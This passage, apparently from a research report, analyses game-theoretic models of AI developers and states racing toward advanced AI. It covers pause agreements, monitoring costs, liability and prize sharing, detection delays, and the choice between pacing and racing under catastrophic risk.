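By month 24 the payoff from cooperating is lower than the 1.0 from racing. The agreement holds until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

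Rival companies may be more alike than these two countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost would allow an agreement to start.

Gan also simulates the risk of catastrophe, which is 80 per cent if both countries race and 27 per cent if both first pause for a year to do safety research. If only the leader pauses for that year, the risk is 29 per cent, so nearly all the reduction comes from the leader's pause. A longer pause by the leader alone would let the follower overtake it, but a joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

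These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a leader developing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a number Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The second is that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes its most advanced system. If the follower's system remains dangerous until it too is complete, the two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a race.

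The date of 18.9 months comes from illustrative payoffs that assume much less danger than the simulation does. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting after a breach, because restarting would probably be fatal. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

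The same difficulty arises in a true standoff, where a developer prefers halting alone to neither side ever halting. If a rival broke the pause and the developer expected it to continue regardless, the developer would stay halted. Better detection would not help unless something other than the developer's own restart punished the breach.

The follower may also gain little by cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still completes its most advanced system first. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Even when all the conditions for cooperation hold, a race is also a possible equilibrium.

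### Signalling restraint

If monitoring and retaliation cannot make a promise credible, a party might have other ways to show that it will keep its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could "tie its hands" by making a public promise that would damage its own interests if broken. It could also offer what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out.

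Patell and Guest identify two problems with costly promises. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that has since gained overwhelming power. Intentions can also change, because governments replace officials and officials change their minds. Patell and Guest find credible restraint difficult to achieve in the hardest case, where rivals are certain that the United States will gain such power. It becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether the advantage is possible, since a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

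A developer's promise to stay paused has the same weaknesses. A fine for breaking it might be small compared with the profits from a lasting lead, and new owners might not share the founders' fears. Giving an outside body physical control over the chips needed for training would be stronger evidence than a pledge, because it would not depend on the developer's future intentions.

Signaling restraint is also risky if no agreement follows. Reich argues that rivals see investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. A developer that works hard for a joint pause may therefore convince its rivals that it will eventually halt alone, which gives them a reason to wait.

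## When the developers themselves create the risk

The simplest model of a standoff treats the risk as exogenous. It assumes that the hazard does not depend on what the developers build, that one halt ends it, and that everyone knows how large it is. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

A developer usually keeps improving its system during a standoff, and a more capable system can do more damage. The developer also decides how much of its staff and computing power to devote to safety. The risk a month later therefore depends on which firms are still building and how careful they are.

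If one developer halts, most of the danger remains if the other developer's system could cause a disaster on its own. No one can assess the hazard with much confidence, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models work, and that these models have an unusually broad range of uses.

### When disaster can follow a halt

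Suppose that after one firm halts, disaster still strikes with probability q, regardless of which firm halted. The halting firm then expects to lose qc instead of nothing. Its rival wins the prize v but faces the same danger, so it expects v − qc. If disaster strikes while both are running, each loses c, as before.

Holding out for a short interval still gains a firm v if the rival halts. But the price of waiting is lower. A disaster costs the firm c, when halting would already have cost it qc on average, so the extra loss is only (1 − q)c. The condition for halting becomes

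h·v = λ(1 − q)c

Firms therefore behave as though a catastrophe were less bad than it is. The chance of disaster before either firm halts is the same as in the worked example if the prize is set to v/(1 − q). For v = 1, the results are as follows (own calculations).

| Chance of disaster after a halt (q) | Disaster strikes before either firm halts | Disaster strikes at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
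| 0.2 | 45% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 95% |

If the firms had kept to their original plans when q rose to 0.5, the overall chance of disaster would have been 70 per cent. The other 8 points arise because firms hold out longer when a halt achieves less.

As q approaches 1, the right-hand side of the condition approaches zero, so fear of disaster stops affecting the decision and even a terrified firm keeps going. A developer that says "if we stop, someone else will do it anyway" is claiming that q is close to 1. If both firms believe this, neither can infer anything about the other's fear from the other's refusal to halt, because every type of firm would refuse.

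### A shared loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this idea to its limit. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner gets something worth V and pays a deployment cost, I. The system is safe with probability p, and otherwise both players lose c, which is public and the same for both. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

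first to deploy: pV − (1 − p)c − I

the other player: −(1 − p)c

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player goes first or second. A player therefore prefers going first whenever V exceeds I/p, however bad the disaster would be. The paper calls this the cancellation effect. But a player expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)c)/p. The "suicide region" is the range between these two values, where a player expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more if its rival deploys.

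With I = 10, c = 100 and p = 0.8, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If V is 25, the first player to deploy expects −10 and the other expects −20. Doubling c raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower limit at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a player that holds back survives and gets about 0. Fear of catastrophe deters an attack there because a player risks the loss only if it attacks.

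This comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys. In the suicide region, both would then get 0, which is better than −10, so a player that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too. That makes it a trust game, but the paper rules out the case where neither deploys by taking the rival's acceleration as the default.

Suppose instead that each player is unsure what its rival will do, and that if both try to deploy at once, each is equally likely to be first. With V = 25, deploying is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 67 per cent likely to deploy. If c doubles to 200, that threshold rises to 86 per cent (own arithmetic). A worse catastrophe therefore does deter players who have some trust in each other.

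The paper's conclusion would be stronger if AGI were steadily becoming more valuable. Once V passed 37.5, each player would want to deploy even if the other never did. Each would then want to deploy just before that point, then just before the other's new date, and so on, moving deployment earlier into the suicide region. How much earlier they would deploy depends on how V and p change during the wait, which the paper doesn't address because it compares payoffs only at a single moment.

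Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have another reason to go first. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first lowers its expected loss from disaster by 10. In the example above, that is enough to make going first better than going second at any value of V. The paper calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with c, so the player that fears catastrophe most may be the most eager to deploy.

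The same belief prolongs a standoff. Suppose a firm puts the chance of a later disaster at 50 per cent if it halts and lets its rival continue, but only 30 per cent if the rival halts. The rival's halt is then worth v + 0.2c to the firm, so its condition becomes h(v + 0.2c) = 0.5λc. Because of the 0.2c term, no firm halts, however large its c, while its rival is more than 2.5 times as likely to halt as disaster is to strike. Without that term, a firm that feared disaster enough would always halt.

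Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race at an expected loss, but in their model the firms choose how dangerous the race is. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, and more speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, making AGI more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

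Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could therefore help in some markets but not others. Fudenberg and Koh describe the race behind this model as static, so the model is better suited to explaining how much firms spend on safety than who would halt first.

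### Liability and prize sharing

A loss stops cancelling out if only the player that deploys bears it, so *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a private liability for deploying an unsafe system. In the example, a liability of 200, or 2c, raises the threshold at which going first beats going second from 12.5 to 62.5, where the players' combined gain from deployment just covers their combined expected loss. A smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

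The figure of 2c includes only the two racers' losses. If a disaster would also cause losses of 1,000 to everyone else, then by the same reasoning the liability would have to be 1,200. The liability also leaves the basic motive in place, because at the new threshold the player that deploys still expects to lose 20, exactly what it would lose by going second.

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the paper proposes that each player deposit the money beforehand. A player that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit its deposit, whether or not disaster followed. The paper concedes that no company or state could post 2c, but a guaranteed forfeit can be much smaller than one that a player pays only when its system is unsafe. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, a guaranteed forfeit of 40 deters as much as a liability of 200. The scheme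 would depend heavily on the quality of the certificate, since a player that obtained one would keep its deposit.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on part of its gains. In the example, giving the loser 40 per cent raises the threshold to the same 62.5. If the players split the prize equally, going first is never better than going second.

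Sharing the prize also works well in the standoff. Suppose that in the original worked example, the firm that outlasts its rival gives the rival 40 per cent of the prize. Outlasting is then worth only 0.2 more than halting, and a firm that halts in time secures 0.4 that a disaster would have destroyed. The chance that disaster comes first falls from 40 to 9 per cent. Rival companies might find it hard to agree to this, since antitrust law restricts what they may promise each other.

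### How far two racing firms go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make the risk of disaster depend on the technology itself. Each of two firms advances its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning from what they have built, but a disaster ends all profits. Neither firm has private information about how much it would lose in a disaster.

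Once its rival has stopped, a firm should continue until the risk of losing its profits outweighs the proportional gain from further progress. For example, it should continue if one more month of progress would raise its profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of losing them. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find upper and lower limits on how far the technology can go.

1. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had reached the same level and stayed there.
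2. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has just stopped should therefore stop immediately.
3. If both are still running at the ceiling, each knows that its own stop would end the race at once. Going further would not be worthwhile even if the rival stood still, and it is worse if the rival advances too. So neither goes past the ceiling.
4. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. A real rival has made some, which in this model never weakens a firm's reason to advance. The last firm running therefore gets at least as far as the floor.

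In one example, firms compete for shares of a growing prize. Progress raises the prize at a rate of 0.3, and when two firms are level, each stands to gain a further 0.5 by taking share from the other. The ceiling is where the hazard rate reaches the sum of these two figures, 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the ceiling is at 3.5 units of progress and the floor is at 1.9.

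The chance of disaster on the way to the ceiling is 78 per cent. If the firms could not take market share from each other, both would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, and the chance would fall to 22 per cent. The table shows what happens when the hazard changes.

| Hazard at the start | Growth rate of the hazard | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 78% |
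| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 95% |

Doubling the hazard at every level makes the race safer overall if the firms go to the ceiling, and halving the hazard's growth rate makes the race more dangerous. The neutrality result does not apply because the firms here stop at a certain hazard rate rather than at a certain accumulated hazard. If the rate rises slowly, they spend longer in danger before they reach the stopping point, but slower growth also postpones the disaster, which these firms value because they discount the future.

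An appendix to the paper covers risk that outlasts the race. If the hazard stays at its peak after both firms stop, stopping only prevents it from growing further. The ceiling in the first row of the table then disappears, because two firms that are level always gain more by advancing than they lose from the growth in risk. As in the standoff with q close to 1, a firm has little reason to stop when stopping cannot remove the danger.

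### When news of a halt arrives late

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps racing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and is still in danger.

Their numerical example has a hazard rate of 1 per unit of time. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's, and the discount rate is 0.1. (These numbers break a condition in the paper, that the discount rate exceed the growth of profits when both firms race, but every payoff is still finite.) For a firm now earning 1 per unit of time, the values are:

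- 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1.18 if both race until disaster;
- 0.74 if it stops now and its rival never finds out.

Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 units. With a delay of 15, news of a stop has a one in sixteen chance of arriving before disaster. Even that chance makes stopping first as good as racing, because stopping together is worth much more.

When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends in a stop. But each firm would still like to stop second. The value of stopping second is the prize of outlasting, v, which is about 0.63 when the average delay is 0.1 and 0.07 when it is 0.01.

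Each firm loses value at a rate of 7.5 while both race past the point where they should have stopped. A shorter detection delay shrinks the prize but not this rate of loss. By the same reasoning as in the basic condition, h·v = λ·c, a firm will therefore wait only for a rival likely to give way within roughly one detection delay. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that, when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the delay. Faster verification would end this war of attrition, but disclosing the firms' stakes would not, because secret stakes play no part in it.

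### Trust and the speed of detection

A firm may also worry that its rival is the type that never concedes. In the standoffs described earlier, an ordinary firm that became convinced of this could end the danger by halting. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a rival that never stops makes disaster certain, so a firm that halts only gives up profit. Even if each of the two firms is 90 per cent likely to be ordinary, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one is not and that disaster follows.

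Ordinary firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop on a known date, or one can stop first and the other follow when it hears the news. In the example, with an average detection delay of 2 units, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is an ordinary firm | What ordinary firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% (low trust) | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% (medium trust) | They may stop together at once or race forever |
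| Above 17% (high trust) | They may stop together at once, and certain racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the high-trust zone, an ordinary firm would rather stop alone than face a rival that is certain to keep racing until it hears of the stop. Two ordinary firms may still race forever, but the maximum chance of this is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is ordinary. When those odds are three times their level at the start of the zone, the chance is at most one in nine.

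Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because an ordinary rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by breaking an agreement to stop together and wait for confirmation. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is about 8 per cent likely to be ordinary.

| Average detection delay | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Firms may stop together or race forever |
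| 0.56 to 2.3 units | Firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.56 units | One firm can stop first and rely on an ordinary rival to follow |

In the middle row, news arrives quickly enough that each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. Better monitoring can therefore end cooperation at first and restore it only after monitoring improves further.

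In this example, however, the reversal hardly matters. If each firm is 8 per cent likely to be ordinary, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that both are, so disaster is almost certain at any speed of detection. The reversal can also happen at higher levels of trust. If the hazard rate is 0.55 instead of 1, it occurs when each firm is 55 per cent likely to be ordinary, but only for delays between 2.8 and 3.5 units (own arithmetic). This seems a weak argument against monitoring AI developers, but it suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring may not be enough.

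*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a different reason for caution about monitoring. Early in a race, reliable checks let a leader slow down if they show that its rival is far behind. Near the end, the same checks may show the rival that it is about to lose, and it may then deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. The paper therefore proposes combining verification with prize sharing.

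### Deploying too early, or waiting for a rival to try first

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms can each release an AI system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. The model therefore applies better to accidents that society survives than to extinction.

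Suppose a safe system earns a monopolist 1 per period, an unsafe one costs it 4.5, and each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. If private tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing extra from releasing early, and doing so loses an expected 0.1, so two firms that maximized their joint profit would both wait.

But if only one firm releases early and its system is safe, it keeps 65 per cent of the market when its rival arrives. With equal weight on both periods, this advantage is worth 0.096 if the two systems' risks are independent and 0.12 if both systems are certain to share the same flaws. In the second case the advantage exceeds the loss of 0.1, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It is more likely when firms build on similar models, because both systems are then more often safe, and the early firm more often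 has a rival whose market share it can limit.

With independent risks, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early. A firm that would not release early alone may do so if its rival does, because the two then split the market and the early loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

Imperfect tests create the opposite problem. Suppose the two systems share the same flaws and private tests catch only 75 per cent of unsafe systems. A firm that waits can learn from its rival's release at no risk to itself. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

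| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Both release early | Only this firm does | Only the rival does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In the first row, one firm releases early, and each would prefer that the other do it. The payoffs are those of a standoff, except that the firms dispute who takes the risk first instead of who gives it up. In the second row, each firm waits for the other to go first, like Levin's penguins, so neither releases early, although both would earn more if they did so together.

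For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is the harm to society divided by 1 + C, where C is the consumers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm, the liability should be half the harm. A larger liability would make the firm too cautious, because it would pay for more than half the harm but earn only half the benefit.

The rule of 2c is much harsher partly because it ignores benefits to anyone outside the race. Competition can still cause early release when liability is set at the right level for a single firm. Regulators could reduce the advantage of going first, or the similarity between systems, but Choi and colleagues doubt that regulators have good tools for either. They see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

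### When nobody knows how great the danger is

Developers who do not know the hazard rate can learn about it from whether a disaster occurs. Suppose two firms in a standoff think the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2 a month, which gives an average estimate of 0.11. After ten months without a disaster, they put the chance of the higher rate at only 14 per cent. Their average estimate falls to 0.046, which makes both firms less afraid even though nobody has made anything safer.

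Firms are slower to halt when they don't know the rate. In the original worked example, firms with costs above 0.48 would have halted within ten months if they had known the rate was 0.11. Without knowing the rate, only firms with costs above 0.57 would have halted in that time.

Disaster still comes first 40 per cent of the time on average, but the chance is about 58 per cent if the true rate is 0.2 and 23 per cent if it is 0.02 (own arithmetic). If the firms had known the rate, the chance would have been 40 per cent in both cases. Not knowing the rate therefore makes disaster more likely when the technology is dangerous, because firms carry on as though it might be safe.

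An accident has the opposite effect. Suppose that after the ten quiet months a system causes minor damage of a kind ten times as common at the higher rate. The firms' estimate of the hazard rises from 0.046 to 0.13. If both see the accident, each becomes almost three times as likely to halt in the following month. As with other public news about the hazard, neither has to halt immediately.

A firm can also learn about the safety of its own system from what happens to its rival's. In Choi and colleagues' model, suppose a firm initially sees a 20 per cent chance that its system is unsafe, its test catches half of all unsafe systems, and the correlation between the two systems' risks is 0.5. A clean test lowers that estimate to 11 per cent. If the rival's system then proves safe, the estimate falls to 5 per cent, but if the rival's system fails, it rises to 43 per cent, well above where it started.

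*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives reasons to doubt that such "warning shots" would slow a race to AGI. If an accident only convinces the players that a catastrophe would be worse, the larger loss cancels out as before. The accident may even hurry a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. But an accident could also convince both players that their systems are less likely to be safe. In the earlier example, if p falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which going first beats going second rises from 12.5 to 20. The players then wait for a bigger prize, although the suicide region also grows and now runs from 20 to 120.

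A period without disaster is less reassuring when the danger comes from new capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* can be read as a model in which disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. The first step carries a 10 per cent risk. After five safe steps, only five possible places remain, so the sixth carries a 20 per cent risk. A year of safe operation gives a developer good evidence about its current system, but the developer may have more reason than before to fear the next one.

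## What discounting and current profits change

The simplest model of a standoff leaves out discounting, even though companies care more about the near future. With the payoffs used so far, including it would not change when anyone halts. A firm that halts gets 0, and 0 next year is worth the same as 0 today. A firm deciding whether to continue for another short interval compares a chance of gaining v with a chance of losing c, and both would come equally soon. Discounting makes a firm mind a distant disaster less, but each type still halts at the same point.

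This depends on halting being worth exactly 0. Sorokin and Winter score disaster as 0 and halting as 1. Once firms discount, that scale is no longer equivalent to the one used here, because a payoff of 1 shrinks while a firm waits for it and a payoff of 0 doesn't. On Sorokin and Winter's scale, the rival's concession rate times the benefit of outlasting it would have to equal λ + r, so a firm with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year would treat a 10 per cent hazard as if it were 15 per cent. A payoff of 0 therefore has to mean no income and no loss from then on.

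### The general condition for halting

Let L be the value of everything the firm expects to earn after halting, and let π be its profit per unit of time while both firms run. Outlasting the rival is worth L + v. A disaster leaves the firm with −c, where c now covers only losses beyond its future income, such as damages. Suppose the firm waits for a short interval, dt, instead of halting immediately.

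1. It earns π·dt.
2. The rival halts with probability h·dt, which gains the firm v.
3. Disaster strikes with probability λ·dt. The firm loses L as well as c.
4. If neither happens, the firm can still halt and get L, but the delay costs it rL·dt.

The firm reaches its point of concession when the gains equal the losses:

h·v + π = λ(L + c) + rL

The discount rate, r, appears only in the last term, so it matters unless L is zero. A value of zero would fit a start-up with one product and no other income. L could be negative if a firm still had to pay for computers it no longer used. A more impatient firm would then hold out longer to delay those payments.

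But L, v and c are themselves present values, which change with r. To see the whole effect of impatience, write them as permanent incomes. Suppose a halted firm earns ℓ a year, a firm that outlasts its rival earns w, and the further losses from a disaster are equivalent to paying d a year. Then L = ℓ/r, v = (w − ℓ)/r and c = d/r. Substituting these and multiplying by r gives

h(w − ℓ) = λ(ℓ + d) + r(ℓ − π)

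The discount rate now multiplies the difference between income after halting (ℓ) and income during the standoff (π). If the two are equal, impatience has no effect. In a price war that loses money for both sides, ℓ is larger than π, and an impatient firm halts sooner. If the standoff pays better than halting, an impatient firm holds out longer, because the profits come now and most of the danger comes later.

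### Is the standoff profitable?

An AI developer can report a loss and still earn more by running its product than by halting it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Its net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from a non-cash charge that grew with the company's valuation. Anthropic was therefore close to breaking even on its operations, but a halt would have made its operating loss larger.

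Much of the company's spending would continue during a halt. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to buying computing power and needs annual revenue on the same scale to recoup the money. Suppose halting a product cut a company's revenue by $5 billion a quarter and its costs by only $2 billion. Income would fall by $3 billion a quarter, so π would exceed ℓ by that amount even if both were negative.

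A firm in this position might well have the money to halt. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover a shortfall of that size for almost eleven years, ignoring its commitments.

### Why slowly rising risk can be worse

The condition for halting can also be written as

h·v = λ(L + c) + (rL − π)

The term in the second bracket does not depend on the hazard rate, so doubling λ no longer doubles the whole right-hand side. The neutrality result, that the pace of risk does not affect the chance of disaster, therefore holds only if π equals rL. When π exceeds rL, slower growth in risk makes the standoff more dangerous.

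Let L = 1, r = 0.05 and π = 0.2, with costs of catastrophe spread evenly between 0 and 1. A halted firm then earns 0.05 a year, a quarter of what it earns during the standoff. Even if the firm with the highest cost of catastrophe is certain that its rival will never halt, it gains by continuing as long as 0.2 exceeds 2λ + 0.05, where λ is the hazard rate. No firm therefore halts before the hazard rate reaches 0.075 a year.

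The table compares two paths of risk. Its last two rows also assume v = 4, so a firm that outlasts its rival earns 0.25 a year (own arithmetic).

| | Hazard rate rises by 0.1 a year | Hazard rate rises by 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone halts | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Chance of disaster by then | 2.8% | 25% |
| Chance of disaster within five years | 55% | 12% |
| Chance that disaster ever comes before a halt | 63% | 81% |

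On the slow path, each year is only slightly dangerous, so firms keep collecting profits while the total risk builds up. The slow path is much safer for the first decade, and its accumulated chance of disaster exceeds the fast path's only after about fifteen years. Anyone who expects a technical solution within those years should prefer the slow path, but it is more dangerous in the long run if no solution arrives.

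In this example, if a tax or a limit on sales reduced the profit π to 0.1 while both firms were running, the first halts on the slow path would come after two and a half years instead of seven and a half. The chance of disaster by then would be 3 per cent instead of 25.

### Developers that choose their speed

Developers can slow down as well as continue or stop for good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI development to a car that could go 200 miles an hour and suggested, "Maybe let's only drive at 90" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

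Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed Amodei's September 2026 call to "pace the frontier", models two firms that can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed. The more capable system poses no danger while it is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard rate either stays the same or grows with how far the system is above the threshold. A pause ends the danger only once safety research has caught up.

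If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time. Its own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at the smaller rate β. Each firm adds up its profits until disaster, discounted at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what a firm does depends on its position:

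- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, and then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. At the threshold it advances at speed g.
- Two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they start slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, but if they start too far above it, they race.

One of the paper's examples is easier to follow if the unit of time is ten years. A firm's own progress then raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. The discount rate is 30 per cent a year, and the threshold moves at half the firms' top speed. If the firms start level at the threshold and pace forever, each is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.05), or four times its current annual profit. If they race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 5, but they face a hazard.

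The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate. If the effective hazard is 9 per cent a year, racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1 + 0.09), or 3.4 years of profit. The table gives the equilibrium strategies when firms consider only current capabilities and the threshold.

| Effective hazard a year | Value of racing, in years of profit | Value of pacing | Equilibria |
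|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% | 2.9 | 4 | Pacing |

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that two firms get by racing together, which is 5 per cent here. Below it, either firm would be better off abandoning a shared pace and racing forever, whatever its rival did.

The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, here 10 per cent. This is the growth in its own profits that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. Above it, a leader prefers to slow down even if its rival never will. The condition applies to the leader because the most capable system determines the danger, so a firm that is level with a racing rival does not reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

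In this model, it is therefore clear who has to slow down first. In the standoff, the firm that feared disaster most had to slow down first, but nobody knew in advance which firm that was.

Over a long enough period, a low risk is again more dangerous than a high one. If the risk is a constant 3 per cent a year, both firms race forever and disaster eventually becomes certain, though there is about an even chance of avoiding it for the first 23 years. At 15 per cent, they can stay at the threshold and never face any danger.

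Firms that remember the past can punish a rival for breaking away from pacing. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rate never exceeds the upper boundary, permanent pacing is possible only when it is worth at least as much as racing. In some cases, these firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop.

### Pauses that a firm can reverse

In the standoff, a firm that halts development cannot resume it. *Racing to Ruin* makes the same assumption, as do models of firms leaving a market, such as *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022). A firm that can resume development risks much less by halting first.

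In the example with an effective hazard of 9 per cent, suppose the leader is at the threshold with a lead of one year's work at full speed. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader can race too. By Fudenberg and Koh's figures, slowing first leaves the leader with 3.40 years of profit instead of the 3.45 from racing at once, a loss of about 1.5 per cent.

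If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the leader gets 3.70. Pacing is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17 per cent likely to join in (own arithmetic). A leader that is sure its rival will race should still race, so racing remains an equilibrium.

Reversible pauses don't help if the firms are already too far above the threshold. Suppose two evenly matched firms face a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year until safety research catches up. At a 30 per cent discount rate, they would pause only if the research took less than about 15 months to catch up, and would otherwise race forever. At a 15 per cent discount rate, they would wait for up to 34 months (own arithmetic).

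### Patience and safety progress

Greater patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows during the race. With a constant hazard, a racing firm gets the same extra growth and faces the same danger every year. Discounting makes later years matter less but doesn't change that balance, so neither boundary moves. If the hazard grows, the most dangerous years come last, and a patient firm gives them more weight.

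In the example, the hazard rate rises by about 3.2 percentage points for each year of racing past the threshold. Applying the paper's formula to other discount rates gives these results, which are this report's own calculations.

| Discount rate a year | Effective hazard a year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% | Pacing |
| 30% | 9.0% | Racing and pacing |
| 80% | 4.1% | Racing |

Faster safety research also favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage firms to race, but it also lets them grow faster without taking any risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong. In the example with a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year, racing is the only equilibrium when safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. At 80 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at 90 per cent only pacing is. But if the hazard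 starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety research moves at a fixed speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. The model already allows for that, since a fixed amount of safety progress each year means less progress at each level when capabilities advance faster. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing undermines much of the research. A large part of safety research evaluates risks so that developers know when to hold back, and these evaluations lose much of their use if competition keeps developers from holding back.

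Amodei's account of pacing suggests a similar link. He says that Anthropic uses the extra time it gets from moving more slowly for "building the model in the right way". If slower firms do more safety research, the threshold rises faster when they pace than when they race. Firms would then have more reason to pace, and a race would be more dangerous than the model implies.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

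The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers have internal models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then promise to pace, race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds by racing too, and a longer lag allows a bigger lead.

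We calculated the longest lag at which pacing can survive by putting the example's growth and discount rates into their formula and assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when racing is only slightly worse than pacing. When the hazard is high enough, even a firm that could cheat unnoticed for years would not want to. However, with any lag in detection, racing together is also an equilibrium, whatever the hazard.

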